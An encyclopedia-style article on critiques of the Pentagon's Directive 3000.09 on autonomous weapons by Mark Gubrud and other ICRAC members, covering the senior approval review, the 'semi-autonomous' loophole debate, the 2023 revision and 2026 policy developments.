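# ICRAC's critiques of the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons (DoD Directive 3000.09)

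## The directive and its critics in ICRAC

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, set the American military's policy for developing and using weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human help. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed it on 21 November 2012, when no other country had announced a policy on such weapons. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it on 25 January 2023.

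Some members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of academics and other specialists, disagreed with the many early readers who saw the 2012 directive as an act of restraint. The physicist Mark Gubrud in particular argued for several years that the Pentagon had cleared the way for autonomous weapons while appearing to restrict them. His case depends on details of the directive's wording, chiefly on who must approve a weapon, which weapons count as autonomous, and how much human judgment is enough.

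### What a directive is and what this one covers

A Defense Department directive is an internal order, not a law. *DoDD Standards*, the department's drafting rules for directives, reserves them for subjects that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary oversees directly and allows them only to set policy, assign responsibilities and delegate authority. Congress does not vote on directives, and a deputy secretary can replace one by signing a new one, as Hicks did.

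Directive 3000.09 applies to the whole department: the Secretary's office, the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It applies to no other part of the government. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out that this leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, which was carrying out its own drone strikes.

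The directive's stated purposes are to set policy and assign responsibilities for autonomous functions in weapons, and to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The 2012 directive defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The glossary lists possible causes of failure, including coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and enemy tampering with the supply chain. The 2023 directive adds that minimizing failure means reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing.

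Under this part of the directive, whether an engagement counts as unintended depends on what the people in charge intended. If a weapon kills exactly the people its commander wanted killed, the engagement was not unintended, even if people had little or no part in the final choice. This part of the policy is therefore about reliability. ICRAC's founders set out to raise the separate question of whether a machine should make that choice at all.

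The directive applies from design through use in the field, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms such as drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (such as wire-guided missiles), mines, or unexploded ordnance. Gubrud did not contest the exclusion of mines, even though a mine kills without anyone deciding at the time. The treaty that Gubrud (2015) sketched could leave out land mines because other treaties already deal with them.

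The 2023 directive also added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, and this exclusion may matter more. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that software that picks targets and assigns drones to them can meet the directive's own test of autonomy. They want the Pentagon to widen the definition to clearly cover such software.

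### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, a person or the machine.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The armed drones of 2012 are a simple example, since they could do much of their own flying but a person picked the target and decided to fire. The category also includes homing missiles that find their target after launch, though Gubrud disputes this classification. Semi-autonomous weapons may use lethal force against any kind of target, including people, without special approval.

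Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Gubrud's example of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System fits this category best. It was a small cruise missile that would have loitered above a battlefield until its sensors found something resembling a tank, a missile launcher or a person. The program was canceled in 2005 amid doubts about its reliability, controllability and legality. By default, the directive allows autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, and only against equipment.

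The directive sets a looser default for one subgroup of autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems (called "human-supervised" in the 2012 text). In these systems the machine selects and engages targets, but an operator can step in and stop it. The Navy's Phalanx gun is the usual example. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes the Phalanx as sensing an approaching missile or aircraft and firing 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at it. An operator has little time to intervene at that speed. The military analyst Peter Singer put the time available to override C-RAM, the land version of the gun, at half a second.

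The 2012 directive allows human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles locally against attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle. It forbids these weapons to select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons meant for any other use need senior review, in which three top officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding.

Instead of using the directive's terms, campaigners often describe humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Human Rights Watch matches these to semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and unsupervised autonomous weapons, but the two sets of terms don't match exactly. Human Rights Watch compares Israel's Iron Dome with the supervised systems, yet it reports in *Losing Humanity* that an operator has to give the command to fire, which would seem to make Iron Dome semi-autonomous under the directive. Human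 Rights Watch's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" also covers systems with a nominal supervisor who has no real chance to intervene.

### ICRAC and Mark Gubrud

Four academics founded ICRAC at Sheffield in September 2009: the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. Asaro chairs the group, which now describes its members as experts in fields including artificial intelligence, robot ethics, international relations, arms control and humanitarian law.

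In their *Mission Statement*, ICRAC's founders asked the international community to start discussing an arms control regime for military robots, and proposed that the discussion consider a ban on armed autonomous systems. They wrote, "Machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also suggested discussing limits on remotely controlled weapons and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot weapons in space.

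The Berlin Statement, issued by a workshop in Berlin in October 2010, goes beyond the earlier proposal to discuss a ban. It declares that machines must not decide on the use of force in conflict and that at least one person must be legally accountable for every such decision. It allows for exceptions where automation has long been customary or protects human life from immediate threats.

By May 2014 governments had begun to discuss autonomous weapons, and Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, declared the first part of the founders' task complete. Two months later Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC’s new mission statement*, published the committee's current demand for a legally binding treaty that would prohibit the development, testing, production and use of autonomous weapons "in all circumstances".

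Gubrud is an experimental physicist who completed his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2010. A biography from ASU College of Law (2013) lists him as a member of ICRAC and places him at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. He has also taught physics at the University of North Carolina. In a post for The New Atlantis (2015), he wrote that he first called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 1988 and repeated the proposal in 2002 and 2004.

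Gubrud's grounds for a ban differ from those of many of his allies. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Gubrud (2012) recounts that he presented the first version of the Berlin Statement and built it around the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill". He regards this as a new principle that need not be derived from the existing law of war. He doubts that existing law would lead to a ban, because human soldiers also fail to tell civilians from combatants, and a commander who knows a weapon's limits might lawfully accept some risk of error. He would permit automatic fire in close-in defenses such as the Phalanx, under strict and continuous supervision.

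This helps to explain why the directive did so little to reassure him. It requires testing and legal review and makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. That partly answers objections based on the law of war, but it does not address the objection that the machine should not be deciding.

### The release and the critical texts

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. It concerns autonomous weapons that did not yet exist but that some experts expected within 20 to 30 years. The two groups concluded that such weapons could not comply with the law of war. For instance, telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding human intentions, which they thought no robot could do. They added that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing,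 and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for a robot's crimes. They called on all states to ban the weapons by treaty before anyone built them.

The Pentagon released its directive two days later. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch gave it a qualified welcome as "in effect a moratorium", a reading that Gubrud rejects. His own criticism appeared mainly in four pieces:

- 27 November 2012: Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gave a first reading on ICRAC's website, six days after the release. The tone is mixed. He approved, for instance, of counting a weapon as autonomous even when a person can override it.
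- September 2013: he published a much sharper article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear and other technological dangers. The committee reposted it on 22 September as ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, with the subtitle "Full speed ahead".
- April 2015: he restated the charge in his post for The New Atlantis, written as a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons was about to open in Geneva.
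- 12 April 2015: Gubrud returned to the *Bulletin* with "Killer Robots in Plato's Cave", which concentrates on the directive's definitions and offers his own in their place.

Another *Bulletin* article, Gubrud (2014), in *Stopping killer robots*, makes the broader case for prohibition.

In his post of November 2012, Gubrud wrote that the Pentagon had "quietly released" the directive just as news of *Losing Humanity* was spreading. He thought its approach "seems calculated to preempt" the report's main argument, that robots cannot meet the requirements of the law. His later research makes it unlikely that the directive was written as a direct reply to the report. According to the article that ICRAC reposted, the Pentagon convened a group to develop the policy in the spring of 2011, and the work took 18 months, so most of the text probably existed before *Losing Humanity* came out. The article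 also says that senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers raised the same legal objection at a meeting in 2003, so the drafters could well have had it in mind without thinking of Human Rights Watch. It is harder to judge whether the Pentagon chose the release date in response to the report.

Gubrud wrote all of these articles and posts for himself and not for the committee, even where ICRAC's website carried them. He marked his essay on the principle of humanity as a personal view that ICRAC had not endorsed. The post of 27 November has no such note, but he alone signed it. The committee stated its own position in its mission statements. All members endorsed the 2009 statement, and the members together updated it in 2014. The Berlin Statement falls between a personal view and a committee position, since workshop participants adopted it by majority vote and 21 of them, including Gubrud, endorsed it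 by name. None of these three statements mentions the directive, and two of them predate it.

Others did not always keep the distinction. *New US policy*, a summary by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign that ICRAC helped to found, quotes "Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control" as saying that the policy "suggests some level of sensitivity" about robots that target humans. Those words are among the most favorable in his post, and someone who read only the summary would probably not realize that he was a critic.

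Sharkey, another ICRAC member, also attacked the directive. Human Rights Watch cites his *Guardian* article of 3 December 2012, "America's mindless killer robots must be stopped". Sharkey said the directive's list of possible failures, most of which are outside a developer's control, showed "the weakness of the whole enterprise".

All four of Gubrud's main pieces concern the 2012 wording, so their criticisms may not all apply to the version the Pentagon issued in January 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a news story on a Defense Department site, that the directive's core was unchanged. He attributed the update to advances in technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment. But the 2023 directive added the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, set up a working group to support the senior review,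 and defined some terms that the 2012 text had left undefined.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders another revision of the directive. It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue the update and requires a review every year.

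## The approval review and the charge of "full speed ahead"

In the senior review, officials decide whether the Pentagon can have an autonomous weapon that the directive doesn't permit by default. Gubrud saw the review as a procedure for approving such weapons.

### How the review works

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempts certain default uses for each category of weapon from senior review and requires review for any other use. A drone that searches an area for tanks and bombs them on its own therefore needs review. So does a sentry gun that selects people to shoot, even if a supervisor is standing by to stop it.

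The three officials who sign are the under secretary for policy; the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer.

The first approval comes before formal development, when the officials have only a design and some plans to look at. They must make sure of five things:

- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.
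- The weapon completes its engagements in the time its operators intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks for more input.
- Safeties and protections against tampering and hacking limit the chance or the consequences of failure.
- Plans exist for testing the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second approval comes before fielding and requires evidence that the weapon and its operators' training allow people to exercise judgment and use the system lawfully. The safeties must be in place, and the weapon's performance must have been tested in realistic conditions. Training and doctrine must explain the limits of the system's autonomy. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The lawyers must also have completed a full review.

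Neither approval applies to early research. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters in January 2023 that the policy does not cover the science and technology phase, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*. That phase includes laboratory work and field experiments. Even the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still in it at the time.

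In cases of "urgent military operational need", the three officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements. Under the 2012 text, the deputy secretary can waive all of them except the legal review. Human Rights Watch, which already regarded the senior review as a loophole, called the waiver a loophole within the loophole and pointed out that the directive never defines urgent need.

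### How Gubrud's reading hardened

In his first post, Gubrud summed up the policy as "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." He gave the Pentagon some credit for this but called it a "thin blanket", because he expected the strongest arms-race pressure to come from machines confronting machines. He also saw a way around the policy in the directive's separate guidelines for approving lethal autonomous weapons, which suggested to him that approval "would not be extraordinary". Until it approved such a program, he predicted, the Pentagon could deny having done so and point to the policy whenever someone asked about killer robots.

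By September 2013 the approval process had become central to Gubrud's argument. In the article that ICRAC reposted, he wrote that the directive draws a line at machines that target people or use kinetic force, but "neither states nor implies that this line should not be crossed". A weapon may cross it once the officials affirm that it meets the listed requirements. He concluded that the policy's message was "full speed ahead".

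He argued that those requirements were not much more stringent than the ones for any other weapon. The 2012 directive supports him, since each of the eleven checks has a counterpart elsewhere in the text that covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons generally, including those exempt from review. Exempt weapons also need realistic testing, safeties, understandable controls, trained operators, a legal review and a design that leaves room for human judgment. The difference is that the review makes three very senior people answer for the result.

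Gubrud also doubted that their assurance could be worth much. He wrote that no mathematical analysis or field test can find every software bug, and that it is very hard to anticipate everything an adversary might try. Human Rights Watch made much the same objection to the testing requirements.

Gubrud also argued that the policy in effect overrode a long-standing resistance to autonomous weapons within the military. The lawyers who objected in 2003 did not think they could ever approve such a weapon. To address their objection, John Canning, the Navy scientist who recounted that meeting, proposed that robots normally have autonomy to attack equipment but not people. Where that was impractical, a "dial-a-level" arrangement would let a robot that ordinarily needed human permission act alone in some circumstances. The directive's defaults look a lot like the first part of this proposal, and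 the senior review could be seen as an institutional version of the second.

Gubrud also cites canceled programs. The most expensive was the Army's Future Combat Systems, which was to include networked drones and robots and, by some estimates, would have cost as much as $300 billion. It was canceled in 2009, after $16 billion had been spent. Gubrud does not show that unease about autonomy led to the cancellation, and a program that expensive could have been canceled for other reasons.

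His better evidence is a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board complained of "material obstacles within the Department that are inhibiting the broad acceptance of autonomy". Carter commissioned the report as an under secretary and later signed the directive.

"Overrides" still seems too strong a word for what the 2012 directive did to the lawyers. It kept their legal review, which is the only requirement that the waiver cannot remove. But by holding commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, the directive may have made that review easier to pass. A reviewer might approve a robot that cannot itself tell civilians from soldiers, provided that its commanders can use it lawfully.

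Gubrud also thought the directive showed weapons makers that the Pentagon was serious. He expected that money for autonomous targeting and fire control would then speed up investment in the United States and elsewhere, even if nobody yet intended to let machines kill on their own.

Gubrud called the policy highly aggressive given how unpopular autonomous weapons were. In a nationwide poll of Americans in May 2013, by his account the first on the subject, opponents outnumbered supporters two to one. People with closer ties to the military, through family or their own service, were more likely to be strongly opposed. The poll came six months after the directive, so it cannot show that the Pentagon defied known public opinion, but it fits Gubrud's suggestion that soldiers were not the ones asking for killer robots.

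### The moratorium reading

Gubrud was disputing a widespread belief that the Pentagon had restricted itself. According to one account he mentions, the directive was a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills another human. Others read it as a ten-year pause to discuss ethics and safeguards.

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic offered a more careful version, in which the Pentagon could for up to ten years develop or use only those fully autonomous weapons that deliver non-lethal force, unless high-level officials waived the policy. They counted the senior review as one of these waivers, so they read the directive as a ban with an exception, while Gubrud thought it allowed the weapons as long as a procedure was followed. The text fits both descriptions fairly well, and the disagreement is about how often officials would give approval.

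The ten-year figure comes from the 2012 directive's closing clause, which set the directive to expire on 21 November 2022 unless the department reissued it, canceled it or certified it as current. A Defense Department spokesman confirmed to Gubrud that such dates are routine and that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, makes the same correction from a position much friendlier to the Pentagon. The clause is also an odd basis for a moratorium, because if the directive had lapsed, the senior review would have lapsed too.

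### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the directive agree with Gubrud that it bans nothing, but disagree with him about how hard the review is to pass. Gregory Allen (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, CSIS, 2022) called the review incredibly rigorous because each of its eleven requirements takes considerable evidence to meet. He thought perhaps the strongest proof was that no Pentagon organization had even tried to get a weapon through it.

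Allen's examples suggest another reason nobody applied for approval. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said he thought current policy required a human in any decision to use lethal force against a person. No such requirement exists, as Allen pointed out, and some of the uses that Pelini thought were forbidden don't need senior review. Kahn likewise reports that some leaders in the department saw the review as a de facto barrier. If officers believed that the policy ruled these weapons out, the lack of applications is weak evidence of how rigorous the review would have been.

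The same confusion counts against Gubrud's view. He expected the directive to signal "full speed ahead", and contractors may have taken it that way. But more than eight years later, at least one of their customers, an officer responsible for developing counter-drone technology, believed that it stood in his way.

### What the 2023 directive changed

The Department of Defense kept the two-stage review in 2023 and altered most of its details.

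| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approval before fielding | The same three | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
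| Supervised defenses exempt from review | Local defense of crewed bases and vehicles | Also networked defense of these from elsewhere, and defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Number of checks | Five, then six | Seven, then seven |
| Who may request a waiver | The three reviewing officials | Any one of the four |
| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly kept | Not mentioned in the waiver clause |

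The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles may loosen the directive the most. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a robot dog carrying supplies, which could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and fire it at a tank formation it happened to meet. The exemption covers only equipment targets, but tanks usually have people in them.

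The networked exemption is harder to interpret. Breaking Defense takes it to mean that a weapon may keep firing after it loses contact with a distant supervisor. But a weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators stop it, and it is unclear whether a weapon that has lost contact still qualifies.

Other changes tighten the review. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes now needs approval unless another exemption covers it. Approval is also required for an existing weapon that gains an autonomous mode and for an approved weapon whose algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Officials must check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and keeps engagements within the intended area as well as the intended time. If the weapon uses artificial intelligence, they must also check it against the department's ethical principles.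 Before fielding, they need proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

The waiver clause became looser and now expressly covers the paragraph that requires the senior approvals, so the deputy secretary can clearly waive the approvals themselves as well as the checklist. A waiver would not remove the need for legal review, because paragraph 2.9.c, which the clause does not cover, separately requires one for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department acquires or modifies. But it might remove the duty to coordinate that review with the Pentagon's general counsel.

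The new working group can also advise program managers on whether their weapon needs approval at all. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association saw this clarity as effectively permission to proceed, because managers would now know which criteria they had to satisfy. Paul Scharre, who by his own account led the group that drafted the 2012 directive (Scharre 2023), agreed that the old text had not explained how to start a review, and he presented the new procedure as a practical improvement. Horowitz called the revisions relatively minor.

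Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published a review of the 2023 directive on their own behalf, not ICRAC's. They welcomed the new geographic limits but found the policy inadequate. For example, the 2012 text said testing would "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but the new one requires only "sufficient confidence".

The two groups also worried about the directive's narrower definition of unintended engagements. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, while the new one covers force "against" them. A Pentagon official told the groups that the change was meant to broaden the term. The groups no longer called the policy a moratorium. They wrote that it does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon, which is close to what Gubrud had said ten years earlier.

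### The record of reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss any particular system. In August 2023 one senior official said, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. This could mean that the first weapons were under review in 2023, or only that officials had begun using the new procedure.

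The 2019 statement is ambiguous. Breaking Defense noted that either no program had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. A third possibility is that developers had classified their weapons as semi-autonomous. Under any of these explanations, Gubrud's November 2012 prediction held up well for the first six years, since the Pentagon could point to a strict-sounding policy and truthfully say it had approved nothing under it. No public case supports his later description of a review that approves weapons with little scrutiny, and none shows the review stopping a weapon, which Allen's side of the argument would need.

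According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the secretary of defense must now tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. Congress may therefore know of approvals or waivers that the public does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (summer 2026) found no reports that the US military had authorized offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

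Weapons developers may not always follow the rules on artificial intelligence that the 2023 directive adopted. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 congressional watchdog report, which found that Pentagon projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines. This finding does not show that any weapon avoided senior review, but it makes a checklist of principles less reassuring.

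### The 2026 order and the new command

The White House order of June 2026 gives little detail about the next version of the directive. The update must account for the rapid progress of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the order's wider policy. That policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also rigorous testing and systems that people can control. A revision that follows the order could make the senior review either easier or harder to pass.

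Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. In a letter that June, he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire against American troops. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents that make the United States lose access to foreign bases.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The order does not require the Pentagon to publish one, though the department would have to notify the defense committees.

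Congress has considered writing parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027, finished on 10 June, would codify the senior review, so a future deputy secretary could not abolish it by signing a new directive. The bill would also set testing criteria for the review and create a repository for data on failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

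The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would also give a central role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning.

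The Pentagon has moved faster on organization. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and reaching initial operating capability by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if legislation does not arrive. Combatant commands are subject to the directive, so unless the Pentagon replaces the 2023 text first, the new command will need senior review or a waiver to use any autonomous weapon outside the exemptions.

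## The "semi-autonomous" category as a loophole

Weapons classed as semi-autonomous do not need the senior review, even if they are meant to kill people. How much the review restrains the Pentagon therefore depends on how many weapons fit the category, and Gubrud thought nearly all the important ones did. In his post for The New Atlantis, he wrote that the category includes "everything that is happening today" and whatever was likely to happen soon.

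### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do

In 2012 the Department of Defense defined a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets by itself, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time its fire and home in. The operator must keep control only of the decision to select the targets.

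The category also includes lock-on-after-launch munitions. The sensor on such a missile, called a seeker, can't detect the target from the launch point, so the missile searches for it in flight. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes how this works in long-range air combat. A computer picks out a distant aircraft, usually by radar. The pilot never sees the aircraft, but decides to attack after considering its altitude, its speed and whether it identifies itself electronically as friendly. The missile carries no data on that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and looks for anything that meets its parameters.

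The missile has no built-in way to guarantee that it will hit the aircraft the pilot chose, so the pilot has to fire in such a way that no other aircraft will be in view when the seeker turns on. The directive accepts this as human selection if the procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. Gubrud disagreed, writing in the article ICRAC reposted that such munitions become "de facto, fully autonomous" at launch.

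### Gubrud's argument

Gubrud made the loophole argument in that 2013 article and developed it in "Killer Robots in Plato's Cave". The argument starts from the fact that only target selection separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon may have all the other technical abilities of an autonomous one.

Yet the 2012 text hardly explains what selection is. The glossary defines it as "the determination that an individual target or a specific group of targets" should be attacked, but does not say what the operator must do. Gubrud asked whether selection meant a commander's decision, an operator's commands to the weapon, or just a "Go" after the machine reports that it has found something. He also asked how an operator may specify the target, for instance by name, type, location or behavior.

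An operator may also select a target before the weapon has found it, then send the weapon to search for it. The weapon then has to determine whether what it finds is the target the operator intended.

The word "intended" widens the semi-autonomous category further. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, but it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use. A weapon that can choose its own targets could therefore meet both definitions if its makers intend it to wait for an operator. Gubrud wrote that such a weapon would need at most "a trivial modification", perhaps a hack, to work without an operator. By his account, at least three companies were already marketing systems like this in 2013.

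He concluded that the Pentagon could field weapons just short of full autonomy without senior review, and that machines would make increasingly complicated decisions while officials described them as merely carrying out human intentions. In The New Atlantis he also accused proponents of autonomous weapons of designing the policy to draw attention away from real weapons and toward futuristic ones. He offered no evidence of that motive there, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

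Two rules in the 2012 directive weaken the point about modification, and Gubrud's *Bulletin* articles mention neither. The first barred combatant commanders from modifying a weapon so that it fell outside the exempt uses, unless they got specific approval. Removing the operator without approval would therefore violate the directive, even though it might be easy. The second required semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. This rule limited what the weapon could do in the situation where commanders would be most tempted to let it operate alone, but it did not clearly cover missiles fired from crewed ships and aircraft.

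### Two missiles

Gubrud's main example was Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which was entering production in 2015. In his description of the company's video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans an approach to defeat the ship's defenses. It does all this without human contact, though it may coordinate with other missiles. At a military robotics competition near Miami in December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon. They didn't answer, but the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

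The 2012 definitions can support that classification. They allow a semi-autonomous missile to find its own route and identify ships, so its classification depends on what the crew selected before launch. If the crew chose one known ship, the missile only has to recognize it. If they chose a particular fleet, the fleet is a specific target group, and picking a ship within it could pass as "prioritizing selected targets". But if they knew only that enemy warships were probably somewhere in the area, they chose a type of target and left the missile to choose the ship. The same missile with the same software could therefore be semi-autonomous on one mission and arguably autonomous on the next.

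The provision for lock-on-after-launch munitions fits LRASM less well, because the provision relies on procedures to keep everything except the chosen target out of the seeker's view. The missile in the video has to distinguish its target from other ships nearby, so the main safeguard would be its own recognition software. Gubrud warned in 2013 that the directive does not restrict the technology a seeker may use to recognize targets.

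The canceled Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is easier to classify because its operators would have launched it into an area without knowing which tank, if any, it would find. Scharre and Horowitz class such loitering munitions as fully autonomous. Gubrud was less sure in 2013 how the Pentagon would classify them, and the 2012 directive left unclear whether a type of target could count as a specific target group.

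According to Scharre and Horowitz, a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no better than a homing missile's. It differs mainly in how long it can fly and how much ground it can search. They compare two weapons that attack enemy radars. Israel's Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, so its operators can send it to look for any radar in a wide area. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a crew that fired it without a specific radar in mind would probably waste it.

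This is a good argument about HARM, because the missile's short flight gives the crew a strong practical reason to choose the target before firing. It is weaker when applied to a missile that can fly a long way and then scan a wide area for ships, as Gubrud says LRASM can.

### The exchange with Scharre and Horowitz

In November 2014, Scharre and Horowitz pointed out that homing munitions date from World War II and that nearly every modern military uses them, and asked whether these were killer robots too (*Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Gubrud replied that December, and Scharre and Horowitz refined their position in the 2015 paper.

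Their example was the German Wren torpedo, which ran straight for 400 meters and then steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at ships they had already found, so the sensor only corrected their aim. They argued that if homing counted as selecting a target, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly 75 years and the whole discussion would be "a lot of fuss for nothing".

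They proposed new definitions to make the human decision explicit. A semi-autonomous weapon would attack only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged", while an autonomous weapon would attack targets that no human had specifically decided on. They avoided using the word "decision" for anything the weapon does because it could raise questions about machine intelligence and free will. In their view, a missile can get much better at recognizing targets without becoming an autonomous weapon, and the improvement may help it hit the target a person chose.

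Gubrud answered in April 2015 that the new wording clarified very little. If a human only has to nominate the target, he wrote, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. He also insisted that machines do make decisions. A missile approaching an unknown ship calculates how well its imperfect sensor readings match its database. Its designers can set a high threshold for attack but can't demand certainty, because then the missile would never hit anything. The title of his article refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of things. Even if a distant operator selects a real ship, the weapon can aim only at an image of one. As for the Wren, Gubrud said that the fuss was about the future.

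Scharre and Horowitz could accept the Terminator example, since a person did decide who should die. They want people to keep the choice of what to attack. Gubrud also wants people to decide whether the object in front of the weapon is that target. The second decision hardly matters when a crew fires a torpedo at a ship it has just found, but it matters much more when a missile must tell warships from cruise liners long after launch. Scharre and Horowitz's proposed definitions treat these cases alike, although their own comparison of Harpy and HARM shows why time and distance are important.

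### "A distinction without a difference"

Gubrud took this phrase from his colleague Heather Roff. In *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2015 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Roff divided a weapon's operation into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Semi-autonomous weapons automate some of these functions. Fire-and-forget weapons such as the Harpy automate most or all of them to some extent, but she still counted them as semi-autonomous because a person had preselected the target, such as a hostile radar.

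She then considered a future weapon that learns what to attack from training data. Because a person chose the data, a military might argue that a person had selected the targets. She thought this argument defied common sense, but the directive did not rule it out. Militaries would then only need to claim that a weapon was semi-autonomous.

Roff wrongly complained that the directive does not define "operator". The 2012 glossary defines it as "a person who operates a weapon system". That is a weak definition, but applying it to a programmer who assembled training data years earlier would be a stretch.

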